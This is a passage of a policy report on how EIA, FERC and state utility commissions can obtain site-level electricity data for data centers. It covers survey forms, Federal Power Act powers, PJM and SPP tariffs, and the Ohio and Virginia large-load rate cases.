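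Approved researchers can work with the individual answers that the tables do not show. CIPSEA requires a common application process open to federal agencies, state and local governments and outside researchers. EIA has proposed security agreements for those who get access. Approved users can use the data only to develop statistical evidence. A state commission could therefore study how climate affects data centers' cooling needs, but it could not look up a site's consumption and use it in a rate case.

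This kind of access could still help an agency that collects declarations from AI developers or data center operators. The agency could give EIA the declarations for 200 sites, and EIA could compare them with its survey answers and publish the average difference. That would probably qualify as a statistical purpose, since the result would describe the group. If the declarations were on average 20 percent too low, the agency would know it needed to inspect meter records, although EIA could not tell it which sites to inspect first. The method would work less well for the largest AI training sites, because an average over three or four of them could reveal too much about each one for EIA to publish.

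## Can utilities be made to report what each data center uses?

EIA probably doesn't need a new law to make utilities report how much electricity each data center buys. Section 13 of the Federal Energy Administration Act covers companies in every phase of energy supply, so a utility can't avoid reporting by arguing that it is not a "major" consumer, as a small data center might. In its regular surveys, EIA has until now asked utilities only for totals by type of customer. A law that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, adds a separate figure for data centers, but that figure also appears to be a total.

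### What the existing forms show

Almost every company that sells electricity to final users files Form EIA-861 each year. For each state it serves, the company reports its sales in MWh, its revenue and its number of customers in each broad customer class. Some companies classify customers as commercial or industrial by their type of business and others by their size or price schedule, so two utilities can put identical data centers in different classes.

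State totals from these reports roughly show where data centers are growing. A research report for the Connecticut General Assembly (2025) cites EIA figures showing that most of the growth in commercial demand between 2019 and 2023 came from a few states, such as Virginia and Texas. Commercial use stayed flat or fell elsewhere. But Texas had also attracted cryptocurrency miners, and in states with flat totals, lower use by offices and shops could have offset demand from new data centers.

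A small utility's totals can reveal much more about a single customer. Suppose a rural cooperative sells 400,000 MWh a year to commercial customers before the hypothetical 100 MW campus opens. The campus buys 613,200 MWh a year from the cooperative and generates the rest itself. In the first full year, the cooperative's commercial sales jump to about a million MWh, and anyone can estimate the campus's purchases by subtracting the old total from the new one. If the other customers' use also grew by 3 percent, the estimate would be 12,000 MWh, or 2 percent, too high. At a utility with 40 million MWh of commercial sales, the same 3 percent growth would be about twice what the campus buys, so nobody could estimate the campus's purchases from the change in the total.

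EIA collects much more detailed data on power plants. Owners report each plant's location, capacity and fuel on Form EIA-860, and its generation and fuel use on Form EIA-923. Owners of many behind-the-meter plants have to file. Owners of plants outside the utility industry also report how much of the output was used on site and how much was sold. An analyst needs these figures before adding a plant's output to a data center's purchases.

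The analyst must also match the plant to the data center. This is fairly easy if the data center operator owns the turbines, but a separate power company may file under its own name and describe its business as electricity generation. EIA has generally limited the two forms to grid-connected plants of at least 1 MW, so a campus that generates all its own power and never connects to the grid could be missing from both the sales data and the plant data.

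### A precedent for one building's meter data

EIA has already made utilities report the electricity use of individual buildings, in the supplier part of its commercial buildings survey. It first interviews someone at each sampled building. If that person can't provide usable energy bills, EIA sends the building's suppliers a form for reporting how much energy the building used and what it cost. The building's owner may decline the interview, but suppliers that receive the form must complete it. EIA bases this duty on section 13(b), which it also uses for its manufacturing survey.

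This is the closest precedent for obtaining a named data center's meter data, though EIA has used it only on a small scale. The survey runs only every few years, and the 2018 round covered a sample of several thousand buildings. EIA also contacts suppliers about buildings whose representatives have already taken part and can help identify the right accounts. If a data center operator refused to cooperate, the utility would have to find the accounts from the site's address, which could be difficult at a campus where each building has its own account under a different company's name.

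Section 13 does not require the customer's consent. Utilities often sign confidentiality agreements with data center developers, and many states restrict the release of customer data, but neither is likely to exempt a utility from answering a compulsory federal survey. A private contract can't cancel a legal duty to report, and state privacy rules usually allow disclosures that the law requires.

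EIA runs the buildings survey under a confidentiality pledge, so the survey is a precedent only for collecting a site's meter data for statistical use. Utilities and their customers would probably resist more strongly if EIA collected the data without that pledge, but section 13 gives EIA the same power to demand the data with or without it.

### What the December 2026 law adds

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act mainly aims to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 in November, and the president signed it on December 3, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). Its best-known provision on data centers concerns who pays for the grid upgrades that data centers need.

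The bill would also require utilities to separately report the electricity they sell to data centers, according to a fact sheet from Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, one of the bill's four sponsors (cited in Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The change would come through Form 861, according to 商傳媒.

Heinrich's description suggests a new customer class, for which each utility would probably report one total per state, because that is how Form 861 treats other sales. The description doesn't rule out site-level reporting, but a sponsor who had won that would probably have publicized it.

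Even a utility's total for all its data centers would reveal how much electricity some individual sites use. If the hypothetical campus were the cooperative's only data center and EIA asked the usual questions about the new class, the cooperative would report one customer, 613,200 MWh and the revenue from those sales. If that revenue were $36.8 million, the campus would have paid an average of $60 per MWh. EIA publishes most of Form 861, so competitors could learn the campus's consumption and price. Operators in this position will probably ask EIA to withhold the figures. Dominion Energy, by contrast, has so many data centers in Virginia that its total would reveal little about any one of them.

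Much depends on which customers count as data centers. On the day Trump signed the law, the Senate passed a follow-up bill, S. 5848, that would exempt data centers from paying for grid upgrades if they mainly provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or other communications services. Johnson (2026), in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*, expects a House vote on about December 8. Johnson, who opposes the bill, quotes an analysis in which the environmental law group Earthjustice warns that the exemption might cover all cloud services and AI services such as ChatGPT.

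Earthjustice concedes that the effect is uncertain, and its warning is about charges for grid upgrades, not reporting. But if Form 861 used the same exemption, the new total could leave out a large part of the industry. It would make more sense for utilities to report sales to exempt sites too, since a site's electricity use does not depend on who pays for grid upgrades.

EIA needs OMB's approval before it can add questions to Form 861. It normally collects the form in the spring and publishes final results in the fall, so if the new question first applies to sales in 2027, the results would probably appear in late 2028. EIA's proposed survey of operators would start with data for 2026.

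### Bills that would go further

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a much more demanding bill in February 2026, which Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026) describes as an attempt to stop data centers from raising consumers' electricity rates. Hawley later voted against the permitting law. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act*, or GRID Act, covers private data centers with a power demand of at least 20 MW, except those run for federal agencies. The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to require the following:

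- Operators would publish each existing site's actual utility usage for the past five years, along with estimates for the current year and the next five.
- Operators would publish estimates for each planned site's first six years.
- Operators and utilities would both publish their service agreements for data centers, including any discounts and the estimated savings.

Five years of past figures would give regulators a history they could not get from EIA's annual survey until the next decade. The service agreements may be just as useful to grid planners, since they often state how much capacity a customer has reserved. The utility and the operator would both have to publish them, so an operator could not keep an agreement secret by failing to report it.

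The bill has a serious gap, however. It would require data centers to use power sources separate from the grid, although existing sites could stay connected for up to ten years if they obtained an annual certificate showing that they did not raise other customers' rates. Electricity from a site's own turbines is not utility usage, so a campus that left the grid could report no electricity from utilities. The definition of a utility includes gas utilities, so the campus might report its fuel instead. But a large campus may buy its gas from a marketer and receive it directly from an interstate pipeline, and the Secretary would then have to decide whether the pipeline counted as a regulated utility.

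A company that broke the rule on leaving the grid would owe at least $1 million a day, but that penalty does not apply to the reporting requirements.

A threshold of 20 MW would exclude many sites that EIA plans to survey. Those sites probably average nearly 16 MW, and a few very large campuses raise that average, so most may be below 20 MW. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8033* (2026), which Representative Landsman introduced in March, sets a higher threshold, a peak demand of more than 50 MW. The Harvard-led study's central estimate implies an average of about 23 MW per hyperscale site. A 50 MW threshold could still miss many hyperscale data centers, even though peak demand is higher than average demand and the study probably underestimates both.

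The Data Center Oversight Act, by contrast, would apply its large daily fines to reporting violations. The Clean Cloud Act, which Representative Steve Cohen introduced in November 2025, would require annual reports from both facility owners and electric utilities, according to a summary on congress.wiki. The government could then compare the electricity an owner reports buying for a facility with the amount the utility reports selling to it.

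These bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

### Which customers are data centers?

A utility knows how much electricity flows through each meter, but it doesn't always know what the customer does with it. A 500 MW AI campus is easy to recognize because the utility will have spent years planning its connection. A server hall inside an office tower is much harder to spot. If the hall uses 8,760 of the tower's 20,000 MWh a year and the whole tower has one meter, the utility can report the hall's use as zero or as 20,000 MWh, both far from the actual figure.

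Patterns of electricity use can help a utility identify data centers, since many draw power steadily day and night. But some factories and hospitals do too, and an AI training site's power use can swing sharply when a job starts or stops. A utility that relied on these patterns would therefore misclassify some customers.

EIA could avoid the problem by asking about every very large customer, whatever its business. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation takes this approach, defining a large load by whether a commercial or industrial site could threaten the grid's reliability. Two senators quoted the definition in the March letter to EIA that Senator Warren's office published. The definition also counts the facilities at one site together, even if they have several connections to the grid. A similar rule would stop an operator from avoiding a 20 MW threshold by splitting a campus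 into ten 15 MW accounts.

The reliability definition sets no minimum size, so utilities would apply it inconsistently. EIA would do better to set a minimum size, collect electricity figures for every site above it, and then remove those that aren't data centers, such as steel mills and refineries. For smaller sites, utilities could ask customers whether they run a data center and roughly what share of their electricity it uses. That share would be only as reliable as the customer's answer, but the total would still come from the meter.

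### Utilities or operators?

Collecting the data from utilities would take less work in some ways than collecting it from operators. Utilities already file Form 861 with EIA every year, while most data center companies would have to learn a new federal form. One large utility could report on dozens of sites from a single billing system. City-owned and cooperative utilities also file Form 861, so EIA could get figures from places where state commissions have little authority over the local utility.

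The utility's figure is also harder for a data center to manipulate. A utility could use the readings stored by large customers' meters to report a site's peak demand as well as its annual total, without asking the operator for anything. Grid planners would find those figures more useful than most of the information about servers that EIA requested in its pilots.

But utility reports will cover less of data centers' electricity use as the centers build more of their own power plants, and the December law may encourage them to do so. In *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability*, written before the law passed, Kircher and Cha (2026) argued that making data centers pay more for grid connections could push developers toward on-site gas turbines. They oppose the law and do not estimate how many developers would switch. Turbines are also expensive, and many sites will still want the grid as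 a backup. If the hypothetical campus replaced all its utility power with turbines, its figure on Form 861 would fall from 613,200 MWh to zero while its computers used as much electricity as before.

A regulator that needs details about computers and tenants still has to ask the companies on the site, but it could independently check the site's total electricity use against utility and power plant records. If the hypothetical operator told EIA that the campus used 700,000 MWh, EIA could add the utility's 613,200 MWh to the turbines' 262,800 MWh and see that the operator's figure was 176,000 MWh too low. It could then ask whether the operator had left out the turbines or a building, or misread a meter.

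## How far does FERC's power to demand information reach?

FERC doesn't regulate sales of electricity to data centers, but it can order investor-owned utilities to report what they deliver to a named site. It can also subpoena a data center operator's records during an investigation, although it has no general power to make operators file regular reports. In 2026, FERC has mostly worked through grid operators' tariffs, the documents that set their prices and terms of service. A grid operator can use its tariff to require utilities to disclose their largest customers.

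### Where federal authority stops

Section 201 of the Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, and leaves retail sales, local distribution and the siting of power plants to the states. A data center, however large, is normally a retail customer.

FERC's authority over rates also largely stops at the main Texas grid, because wholesale sales within that grid do not count as interstate commerce.

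The Supreme Court explained how to apply this division in *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016). FERC had required grid operators to pay consumers for cutting their electricity use at the same price they paid power plants for producing it. Power suppliers objected that FERC was in effect changing the retail price, since a factory that keeps running gives up the payment. The court upheld the rule 6 to 2. It asked whether the payments directly affected wholesale rates and whether FERC was regulating retail sales. The payments lowered wholesale prices, and states still set retail prices, so FERC had stayed within its authority even though retail customers bought less electricity.

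By the same reasoning, when a grid operator pays a data center to use less electricity, FERC can require the data center to prove the reduction with meter readings. FERC still can't set the price the data center pays its utility or regulate everything that influences wholesale prices. For example, the supply of AI chips affects how many data centers open and therefore the price of electricity, but the effect is too indirect to give FERC authority over chips.

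FERC's power can also reach some data centers that buy transmission separately from energy, which certain states and utilities allow. The Supreme Court confirmed in *New York v. FERC* (2002) that FERC regulates this service even when the buyer is a retail customer. A grid operator's tariff could then require the data center itself to report information.

### Five powers to demand information

FERC's power to demand information covers more companies than its power to set prices. The table shows whether each main provision could apply to a data center operator or its utility.

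| Section of the act | Subject | Data center operator | Its utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301 | Company records | Only if it is a public utility or has corporate ties to one | Yes, if it is a public utility |
| 304 | Annual and special reports | Only if it is a public utility | Yes, if it is a public utility |
| 307 | Investigations and subpoenas | Yes, for relevant records | Yes, for relevant records |
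| 311 | Studies to support new laws | Probably, with a section 307 subpoena | Probably, even if a city owns it |
| 220 | Wholesale and transmission markets | Only if it takes part in those markets | Yes, but not about retail sales |

In the Federal Power Act, a "public utility" is a company that owns or runs facilities for interstate transmission or wholesale sales. The term covers grid operators and most investor-owned utilities. It excludes city-owned utilities and many cooperatives, so FERC can't use sections 301 and 304 to demand information from an excluded cooperative, even if it serves a large data center campus.

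Section 301 lets FERC tell public utilities which records to keep, inspect those records, and demand copies of contracts and other documents. The records can cover distribution and retail deliveries as well as wholesale business. FERC could therefore ask an investor-owned utility for the hypothetical campus's hourly meter readings and service contract. FERC would need to connect the request to its own work, which should be easy for a site large enough to affect transmission planning.

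Section 304 lets FERC require regular reports and specific answers to its questions, including about the delivery and use of electricity. FERC already collects an annual report, Form 1, in which large utilities list their sales under each retail rate schedule. If a utility creates a schedule for one data center, Form 1 shows how much electricity that data center bought during the year. FERC could ask for the same figure for every customer above 50 MW. A nationwide questionnaire would need approval from OMB, though FERC's members can override a refusal.

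These two sections rarely reach a data center operator, but some technology companies own businesses that sell wholesale power. Google has owned one since 2010. FERC can examine the records of a public utility's parent company, and of other companies the parent controls, as far as they relate to the utility's business. If the subsidiary supplied one of the parent's data centers, FERC could ask about those deliveries but could not inspect unrelated server logs.

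Section 307 reaches data center operators more directly because it lets FERC subpoena relevant records from anyone in the country, including a retail customer. FERC can use it to investigate possible violations, prepare rules, or gather information about transmission and wholesale sales.

FERC has already pursued large electricity users in this way. In 2013 it ordered Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine, to pay $5 million for manipulating a program that paid consumers to cut their use. FERC found that the mill had reduced its on-site generation while New England's grid operator was measuring its normal demand. The mill then collected payments for reductions it made only by returning to its usual operations. A data center with its own turbines could attempt the same fraud, and an investigator would need records from both the utility's meter and the turbines to detect it.

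A company that receives a subpoena can argue in court that its records are irrelevant or the request is too broad. Denying that FERC has authority over it would be less likely to stop the inquiry. In *Endicott Johnson Corp. v. Perkins* (1943), the Supreme Court enforced a Labor Department subpoena without first deciding whether the law in question covered the company's plants. But section 307 is much better suited to investigating a few sites than to conducting an annual census of 1,400 sites.

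Section 311 has the broadest subject matter. It calls for studies of the generation, transmission, distribution and sale of electricity throughout the United States, "whether or not otherwise subject to the jurisdiction of the Commission". The studies must serve as a basis for recommending laws to Congress. They can cover Texas and city-owned utilities, as well as contracts with commercial and industrial customers.

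Section 311 covers the sale and generation of electricity but does not mention its consumption. At the hypothetical campus, FERC could still account for the full 100 MW by asking about the utility's 70 MW sale and the turbines' 30 MW of generation. The section gives much weaker support for asking how the AI developer and the bank divide that power.

It is less clear that FERC holds this power. The 1977 act that created FERC lists sections 301 and 307 among the powers FERC can use for its own work, but omits sections 304 and 311. The same act gives the Secretary of Energy many powers it doesn't assign to FERC. FERC has nevertheless used section 304 for its utility reports for decades. If a company challenged a study under section 311, FERC could point out that section 307 separately allows investigations to support new legislation. And if the power does belong to the Secretary, EIA might be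 able to use it.

Section 220, which Congress added in 2005, lets FERC collect information from "any market participant" about the price and availability of wholesale power and transmission. Most data centers buy power at retail, so they probably don't participate in the markets the section covers. A data center that sold surplus power from its turbines to the grid might, but FERC would learn about those sales rather than how much electricity the site used.

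A 2011 gas case suggests that courts would resist a broader reading. FERC had used a nearly identical provision of the Natural Gas Act to make pipelines operating within a single state post information about their gas flows. In *Texas Pipeline Association v. FERC*, a federal appeals court struck down the requirement because another part of the act excluded those pipelines from FERC's authority. A data center operator could make a similar argument based on section 201, but the case would help less against a demand under section 311, which expressly covers matters outside FERC's usual jurisdiction.

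Section 215 covers users of the high-voltage network as well as its owners and operators, so the North American Electric Reliability Corporation could register some large data centers and apply reliability standards to them directly.

### Why penalties favor tariffs

FERC can impose much larger fines for violating a tariff than for ignoring a request for a report. The civil penalty for violating the part of the act on transmission and wholesale rates, or a FERC order under it, is up to $1,584,648 a day, and FERC applies the same maximum to violations of tariffs it has approved. That maximum is about 120 times EIA's and more than twice the daily electricity bill of a 500 MW site at $60 per MWh.

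Sections 301, 304, 307 and 311 are in a different part of the act. Congress set the penalty for a public utility that willfully fails to file a required report at $1,000, and inflation adjustments have raised it to only a few thousand dollars. Willfully defying a subpoena is a misdemeanor punishable by a fine of up to $1,000 and up to a year in prison. FERC can also ask a court to order compliance. Knowing and willful violations of the act can bring heavier criminal penalties, but prosecutors would have to prove intent.

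A reporting duty written into a tariff is therefore easier to enforce. A grid operator can propose one under section 205, and FERC accepts it if the terms are just, reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. FERC can also demand changes under section 206, but it must first find that the existing tariff fails that test.

The duty to supply information usually falls on the utility that buys transmission to serve the data center. The utility must get any information it lacks from the data center, typically by making disclosure a condition of service. FERC can demand the data from the grid operator, which is itself a public utility. Since 2012, FERC has relied on sections 301 and 307 to require grid operators to send it market data continuously.

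### The Energy Department's proposal and FERC's response

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write national rules for connecting large loads to the transmission network. The proposal would have applied to loads above 20 MW. It rested on the argument that connecting a customer to interstate transmission is part of transmission service. FERC already regulates these connections for power plants.

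Many state regulators replied that connecting a retail customer is part of serving that customer, and so falls under state jurisdiction. They worried that a developer could use a federal connection process to avoid state decisions about who may sell it power and who pays for new equipment. The docket drew more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to the Troutman Energy Report.

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered PJM and other grid operators to justify their tariffs or propose changes, but it did not adopt a national rule. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) describes this as less than the Trump administration wanted. The orders did not cover utilities in regions without a grid operator, which include most of the Southeast.

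FERC's order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), claims exclusive authority over how grid operators and transmission owners study requests for transmission to serve large loads. These studies determine which new lines and substations a region needs, and their cost goes into transmission rates. FERC acknowledged that states would continue to regulate retail sales, the choice of retail supplier, and the siting and construction of large-load projects. It left open whether it has authority over other aspects of connecting large loads.

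FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kilovolts. It was concerned that PJM's tariff does not require the following information:

- Utilities do not have to give PJM hourly forecasts or live readings for large loads.
- They do not have to disclose similar requests they have pending for the same customer.
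- Transmission owners do not have to install equipment that can record very fast changes in a large load's demand.

The second gap makes forecasts unreliable. If a developer asks three utilities to serve the same planned 500 MW campus, PJM could count 1,500 MW of new demand when at most 500 MW will appear. A rule that covers only requests to a single utility would not reveal the duplication, so PJM also needs to know who the end customer is.

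FERC had already approved similar requirements in January 2026, when it accepted a tariff change from the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States. SPP's rules cover new loads of at least 10 MW on lines of 69 kilovolts or less and at least 50 MW on higher-voltage lines. Companies that register these loads must send SPP live readings and additional forecasts. The transmission owner must also install, at the transmission customer's expense, a device that measures the load's effect on the grid many times a second.

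SPP's tariff is the clearest evidence that FERC can get facility-level data reported without regulating the retail sale. But the live readings, like those from a utility's meter, would not include electricity generated by a campus's own turbines.

FERC is dealing with on-site generation in a separate PJM case. PJM's rules used to let utilities subtract any amount of behind-the-meter generation from the load on which they pay for transmission. FERC has accepted a 50 MW threshold that excludes backup power, according to the National Law Review. The hypothetical campus's 30 MW of turbines would presumably stay below the threshold, but 100 MW would exceed it, and PJM would then need to know the site's full consumption to calculate the transmission charge correctly.

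### What states want from the data

State officials who resist federal control over large customers often want more federal transparency. At a February 2026 meeting with FERC, the chair of Virginia's commission said that more openness by grid operators would help states identify the transmission costs that large loads cause. Iowa's chair said that a state can't assign a cost to the customer responsible without seeing what caused it.

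FERC responded in the June order by questioning whether PJM's tariff could remain lawful without a public, searchable database. In it, PJM would post the total large load proposed in each transmission pricing zone, the grid upgrades needed for each transmission request, and their estimated costs. Although the load figures would be totals, the list of upgrades could point to individual sites. For example, a new substation in a rural area with one proposed campus would be easy to match to its customer. FERC asked PJM to look for ways to protect confidential information while preserving transparency.

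Consumer advocates from five states complained that the order did not address who should pay for the upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026). FERC argues in the order that it can set transmission rates, while states decide how to divide the costs among retail customers. Better information would help states divide those costs, but they could still do it badly.

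Grid operators filed their main proposals on November 16. PJM proposed to study large loads and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC had suggested large load studies take no more than 60 to 90 days, so PJM will have to justify the longer timetable. Other grid operators focused on flexible demand, customers that bring their own generating capacity, and cost transparency. FERC does not appear to have ruled on the proposals yet.

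### PJM's registry of large loads

In July 2026, PJM's board announced a proposed registry of new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. It would record each customer's location and service area, and whether the customer has its own power supply, according to Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*. The companies that run local distribution networks would have to provide the information, and the American Public Power Association reported that PJM would publish the location and size of the loads, subject to confidentiality rules.

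PJM wanted the registry partly to improve its forecasts and partly to decide whose power to cut during a shortage. From June 2027, new large loads without enough supply of their own would have had to reduce their use before other customers. PJM tried to keep this plan within federal jurisdiction. It would have assigned reductions to zones and let states and local utilities divide them among customers, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*.

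On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan. It found that the power cuts intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). *Strike Two* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026) reported that FERC kept "two small pieces". The registry is probably one of them, because *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (Breslin, 2026) reported that the way the grid tracks huge new users would still change. The approved terms may differ from those PJM announced in July.

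If the registry did survive, the ruling fits the distinction between collecting information and regulating service. PJM needs to know about a new 500 MW customer to plan a transmission network that FERC regulates. Deciding which retail customers lose power first interferes much more with the states' role. The registry would also have fewer uses after the ruling, since PJM can't use it to run the plan that FERC rejected.

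From the registry, PJM would learn where the hypothetical campus is, which utility serves it, how much power it may need and that it has turbines. The registry would not necessarily include how much electricity the campus actually uses, or the names of the AI developer and the bank. It would also leave out data centers that were already operating, including many of those in Northern Virginia. PJM could fill some of these gaps by combining the registry with readings from substations that serve a single site.

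### Transmission charges under the December 2026 law

The law that President Trump signed on December 3 may give FERC a stronger reason to ask for individual data centers' figures. As introduced, the bill required utilities to charge data centers more for transmission and use the extra money to lower other customers' charges. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers could pay $55 billion under these provisions, $35 billion more than they otherwise would.

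To apply such a charge, a utility has to decide which customers are data centers and measure how much each one uses the network. In PJM, a utility's basic transmission charge depends on its customers' demand at peak times. At an illustrative rate of $60,000 per MW a year, the hypothetical campus would account for $4.2 million if it took 70 MW from the grid at the peak, or $6 million if its turbines were down for repairs and it took 100 MW. The utility would therefore need hourly readings of the campus's demand from the grid.

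FERC reviews transmission rates and can examine the records that investor-owned utilities use to calculate them, so it could check whether a utility had left out a data center or understated the center's peak demand. The charge alone does not require utilities to publish each site's figures, and a utility might submit only totals unless FERC asked for more. Operators would also have a new reason to dispute whether they run a data center, especially if Congress passes the follow-up bill exempting some communications and internet businesses.

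## What can states learn from tariff cases and their own reporting laws?

A state utility commission can usually obtain a named data center's meter readings by ordering the utility that serves it to produce them, but the public seldom sees those readings. Recent tariff cases in Ohio and Virginia put data centers' combined demand on the public record but revealed little about any one site's electricity use. A few state and city laws go further, and California's Energy Commission already collects meter data for individual customers.

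### What a commission can demand

State legislatures typically let a utility commission supervise investor-owned utilities, set their prices, inspect their books and question their employees. The commission can therefore ask a utility for the hypothetical campus's account names, hourly demand and service contract. It can use the answers to set the campus's rates, which it could not do with answers EIA collected under its confidentiality pledge.

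A utility has strong reasons to comply. In Ohio, a utility that disobeys the commission can owe up to $10,000 a day for each violation, a little less than EIA's maximum fine. The larger risk is that the commission will refuse to let the utility recover costs it can't justify. For example, a utility that wants its customers to pay for a new power line has to show who needs it.

The commission usually has no such power over the data center, which is only a customer. It can't normally order the operator to file an annual report or open its rack meters to inspection, so at the hypothetical campus it would need the operator's cooperation to get figures for the turbines and the tenants. But it can approve terms of service that require the utility to collect information before connecting a site. Many commissions can also subpoena witnesses, and a company that joins a case as a party has to answer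 the other parties' questions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined both the Ohio and the Virginia cases.

### How data come out in a tariff case

A large-load tariff sets special terms for very big customers, usually a long contract and a minimum monthly payment. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that utilities and regulators are adopting these tariffs partly to weed out speculative projects. Some state legislatures now require them, and *Data Center Energy Impacts and State Responses* (Fitzpatrick, 2025) lists Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri and Oregon.

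The utility starts a case by filing the proposed tariff with written testimony explaining why it needs the tariff. The testimony usually includes forecasts and total demand, since the utility has to show that the problem the tariff addresses is real. Consumer advocates, environmental groups and large customers then ask to join the case.

The parties next send each other written questions, a process called discovery. This is the best opportunity to get facility-level data, because a party can ask for something as specific as the monthly peak demand of every customer above 25 MW. The utility will often supply such figures only under a protective order or a private confidentiality agreement. The answers enter the public record only if a party puts them into its testimony or offers them as an exhibit. If they are confidential, the party files the full version under seal and a redacted version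 for the public.

The parties often settle some or all of the case before the hearing. At the hearing, lawyers question the witnesses, and the commission may close the room to the public when confidential figures come up. The commission then issues its order, and the utility files the final tariff. If the order requires regular compliance reports, the utility may have to keep providing data for years.

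Utilities also sign special contracts with individual customers. These can reveal more than a tariff because each covers one company, but commissions often let the utility redact the price and quantity. Some states have negotiated agreements for technology companies to pay part of the cost of serving them, but Fitzpatrick notes that the details are not always public.

### AEP Ohio's data center tariff

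AEP Ohio serves much of the Columbus area, where Amazon, Google and Meta have large data centers. In March 2023 it stopped signing contracts with new data centers in central Ohio because it doubted that the transmission network could carry the load. It applied for a special tariff in May 2024, and the state commission approved one on July 9, 2025. Walmart (2025) submitted the commission's order in a Florida rate case.

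By October 2024, the parties were backing two competing settlements. The data center companies and their allies wanted the new terms to cover any new customer above 50 MW, but only where AEP Ohio could prove a shortage of transmission capacity. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff and the state's consumer advocate wanted the terms to cover only data centers, regardless of location. The commission adopted the second settlement with a change to the collateral rules.

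The tariff covers new data center loads above 25 MW, including expansions of more than 25 MW at existing sites. A customer can take up to four years to reach its full demand and must then stay for eight more years. It can leave after five of those eight years if it pays three years of minimum charges.

AEP Ohio's earlier tariff billed data centers for at least 65 percent of their contracted capacity, according to the law firm Vorys. The new minimum rises with size to as much as 85 percent. For a customer that contracts for *C* megawatts, where *C* is more than 75, the minimum is the smaller of

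57.5 + (*C* − 75) and 0.85 × *C*

Suppose the hypothetical campus contracts for 100 MW so that it can keep running when its turbines are down. AEP Ohio would bill it for at least 82.5 MW, even in a month when its meter showed a steady 70 MW draw from the grid. Treating billed demand as actual use would overstate the campus's purchases that month by almost a fifth.

The public record contains useful totals for central Ohio. Peak demand there was about 4,000 MW, including 600 MW from data centers. Signed contracts would add another 4,400 MW by 2030, all but 400 MW of it for data centers. More than 50 customers had also asked for over 30,000 MW at about 90 sites. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff* directs readers to the case's public online docket, but the order does not break these totals down by site.

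The commission also sealed some documents, including emails between AEP Ohio and a witness for a blockchain trade association, and workpapers and membership details from a manufacturers' group. The order does not describe any of them as data centers' meter readings. AEP Ohio had received the workpapers during discovery under a protective agreement, so its experts could examine an analysis withheld from the public. Ohio law makes information in the commission's possession public unless an exemption applies, such as the one for trade secrets.

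The seal lasts 24 months and expires on July 9, 2027, unless the party that requested it asks for an extension at least 45 days before then. The same time limit on sealing customers' load data would eventually let outsiders compare each project's forecast with its actual electricity use.

Several parties complained about information they had never received. Sidecat, a Meta subsidiary, said AEP Ohio had justified its halt on new contracts with a one-page summary of three load scenarios. An association of retail electricity suppliers pointed out that AEP Ohio had forecast almost no growth in a filing the same month the halt began. AEP Ohio replied that it had avoided reporting load that was too speculative.

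The commission found AEP Ohio's evidence of a transmission shortage sufficient. It told two trade groups that if they believed AEP Ohio was withholding relevant documents, they should have complained during discovery rather than in their final briefs. An outsider who wants site-level data therefore needs to know early which records exist. The order's closing instructions require AEP Ohio to file its final tariff and notify customers, but not to report regularly on how much electricity data centers use.

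### Dominion's GS-5 class

Virginia took a different approach and opened its new rate class to any type of business, although data centers will probably dominate it. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025), issued on November 25, created the GS-5 class for Dominion customers with a demand of at least 25 MW on one contiguous site and a load factor (average demand divided by peak demand) of at least 75 percent. The class starts on January 1, 2027.

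Dominion has to examine each large customer's demand to apply this test. If the hypothetical campus averaged 70 MW from the grid and peaked at 80 MW, its load factor would be 87.5 percent and it would belong in GS-5. If a turbine failure once pushed its peak to 100 MW, its load factor would fall to 70 percent and it might not qualify. In either case, Dominion would have the site's average and peak demand on file, and the commission could ask for both.

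New customers will sign 14-year contracts, which can include up to four years of gradual growth. They will pay transmission and distribution charges on at least 85 percent of their contracted demand, and generation charges on at least 60 percent. They must also post collateral of $1.5 million per MW, reduced by up to 70 percent for customers with good credit, so a 100 MW contract would require between $45 million and $150 million.

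The most useful public figures describe the class as a whole. Dominion's cost study found that the company earned a return of 6.28 percent from the customers who would make up GS-5, compared with 20.75 percent from those who would remain in the existing class for large users. Residents had complained that they were subsidizing data centers. The commission told Dominion to propose new ways of dividing costs between classes. This did not require publishing anything about a particular site.

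The commission also ordered several kinds of continuing disclosure:

- Dominion must report to the commission's staff each year the total load served under two market-based rate schedules that data centers often use.
- It must report the total contracted capacity that customers have given up or transferred. The commission has not decided whether even this total is confidential.
- It must collect information that Appalachian Voices, an environmental group, requested for future reviews of the GS-5 class.
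- It had until February 2, 2026 to submit its process for connecting large loads for examination in a separate public case.

None of these requires Dominion to publish a named site's consumption. Parties to a Virginia case can normally see sealed information if they agree to keep it confidential, so a consumer advocate could check one campus's load but not disclose it publicly.

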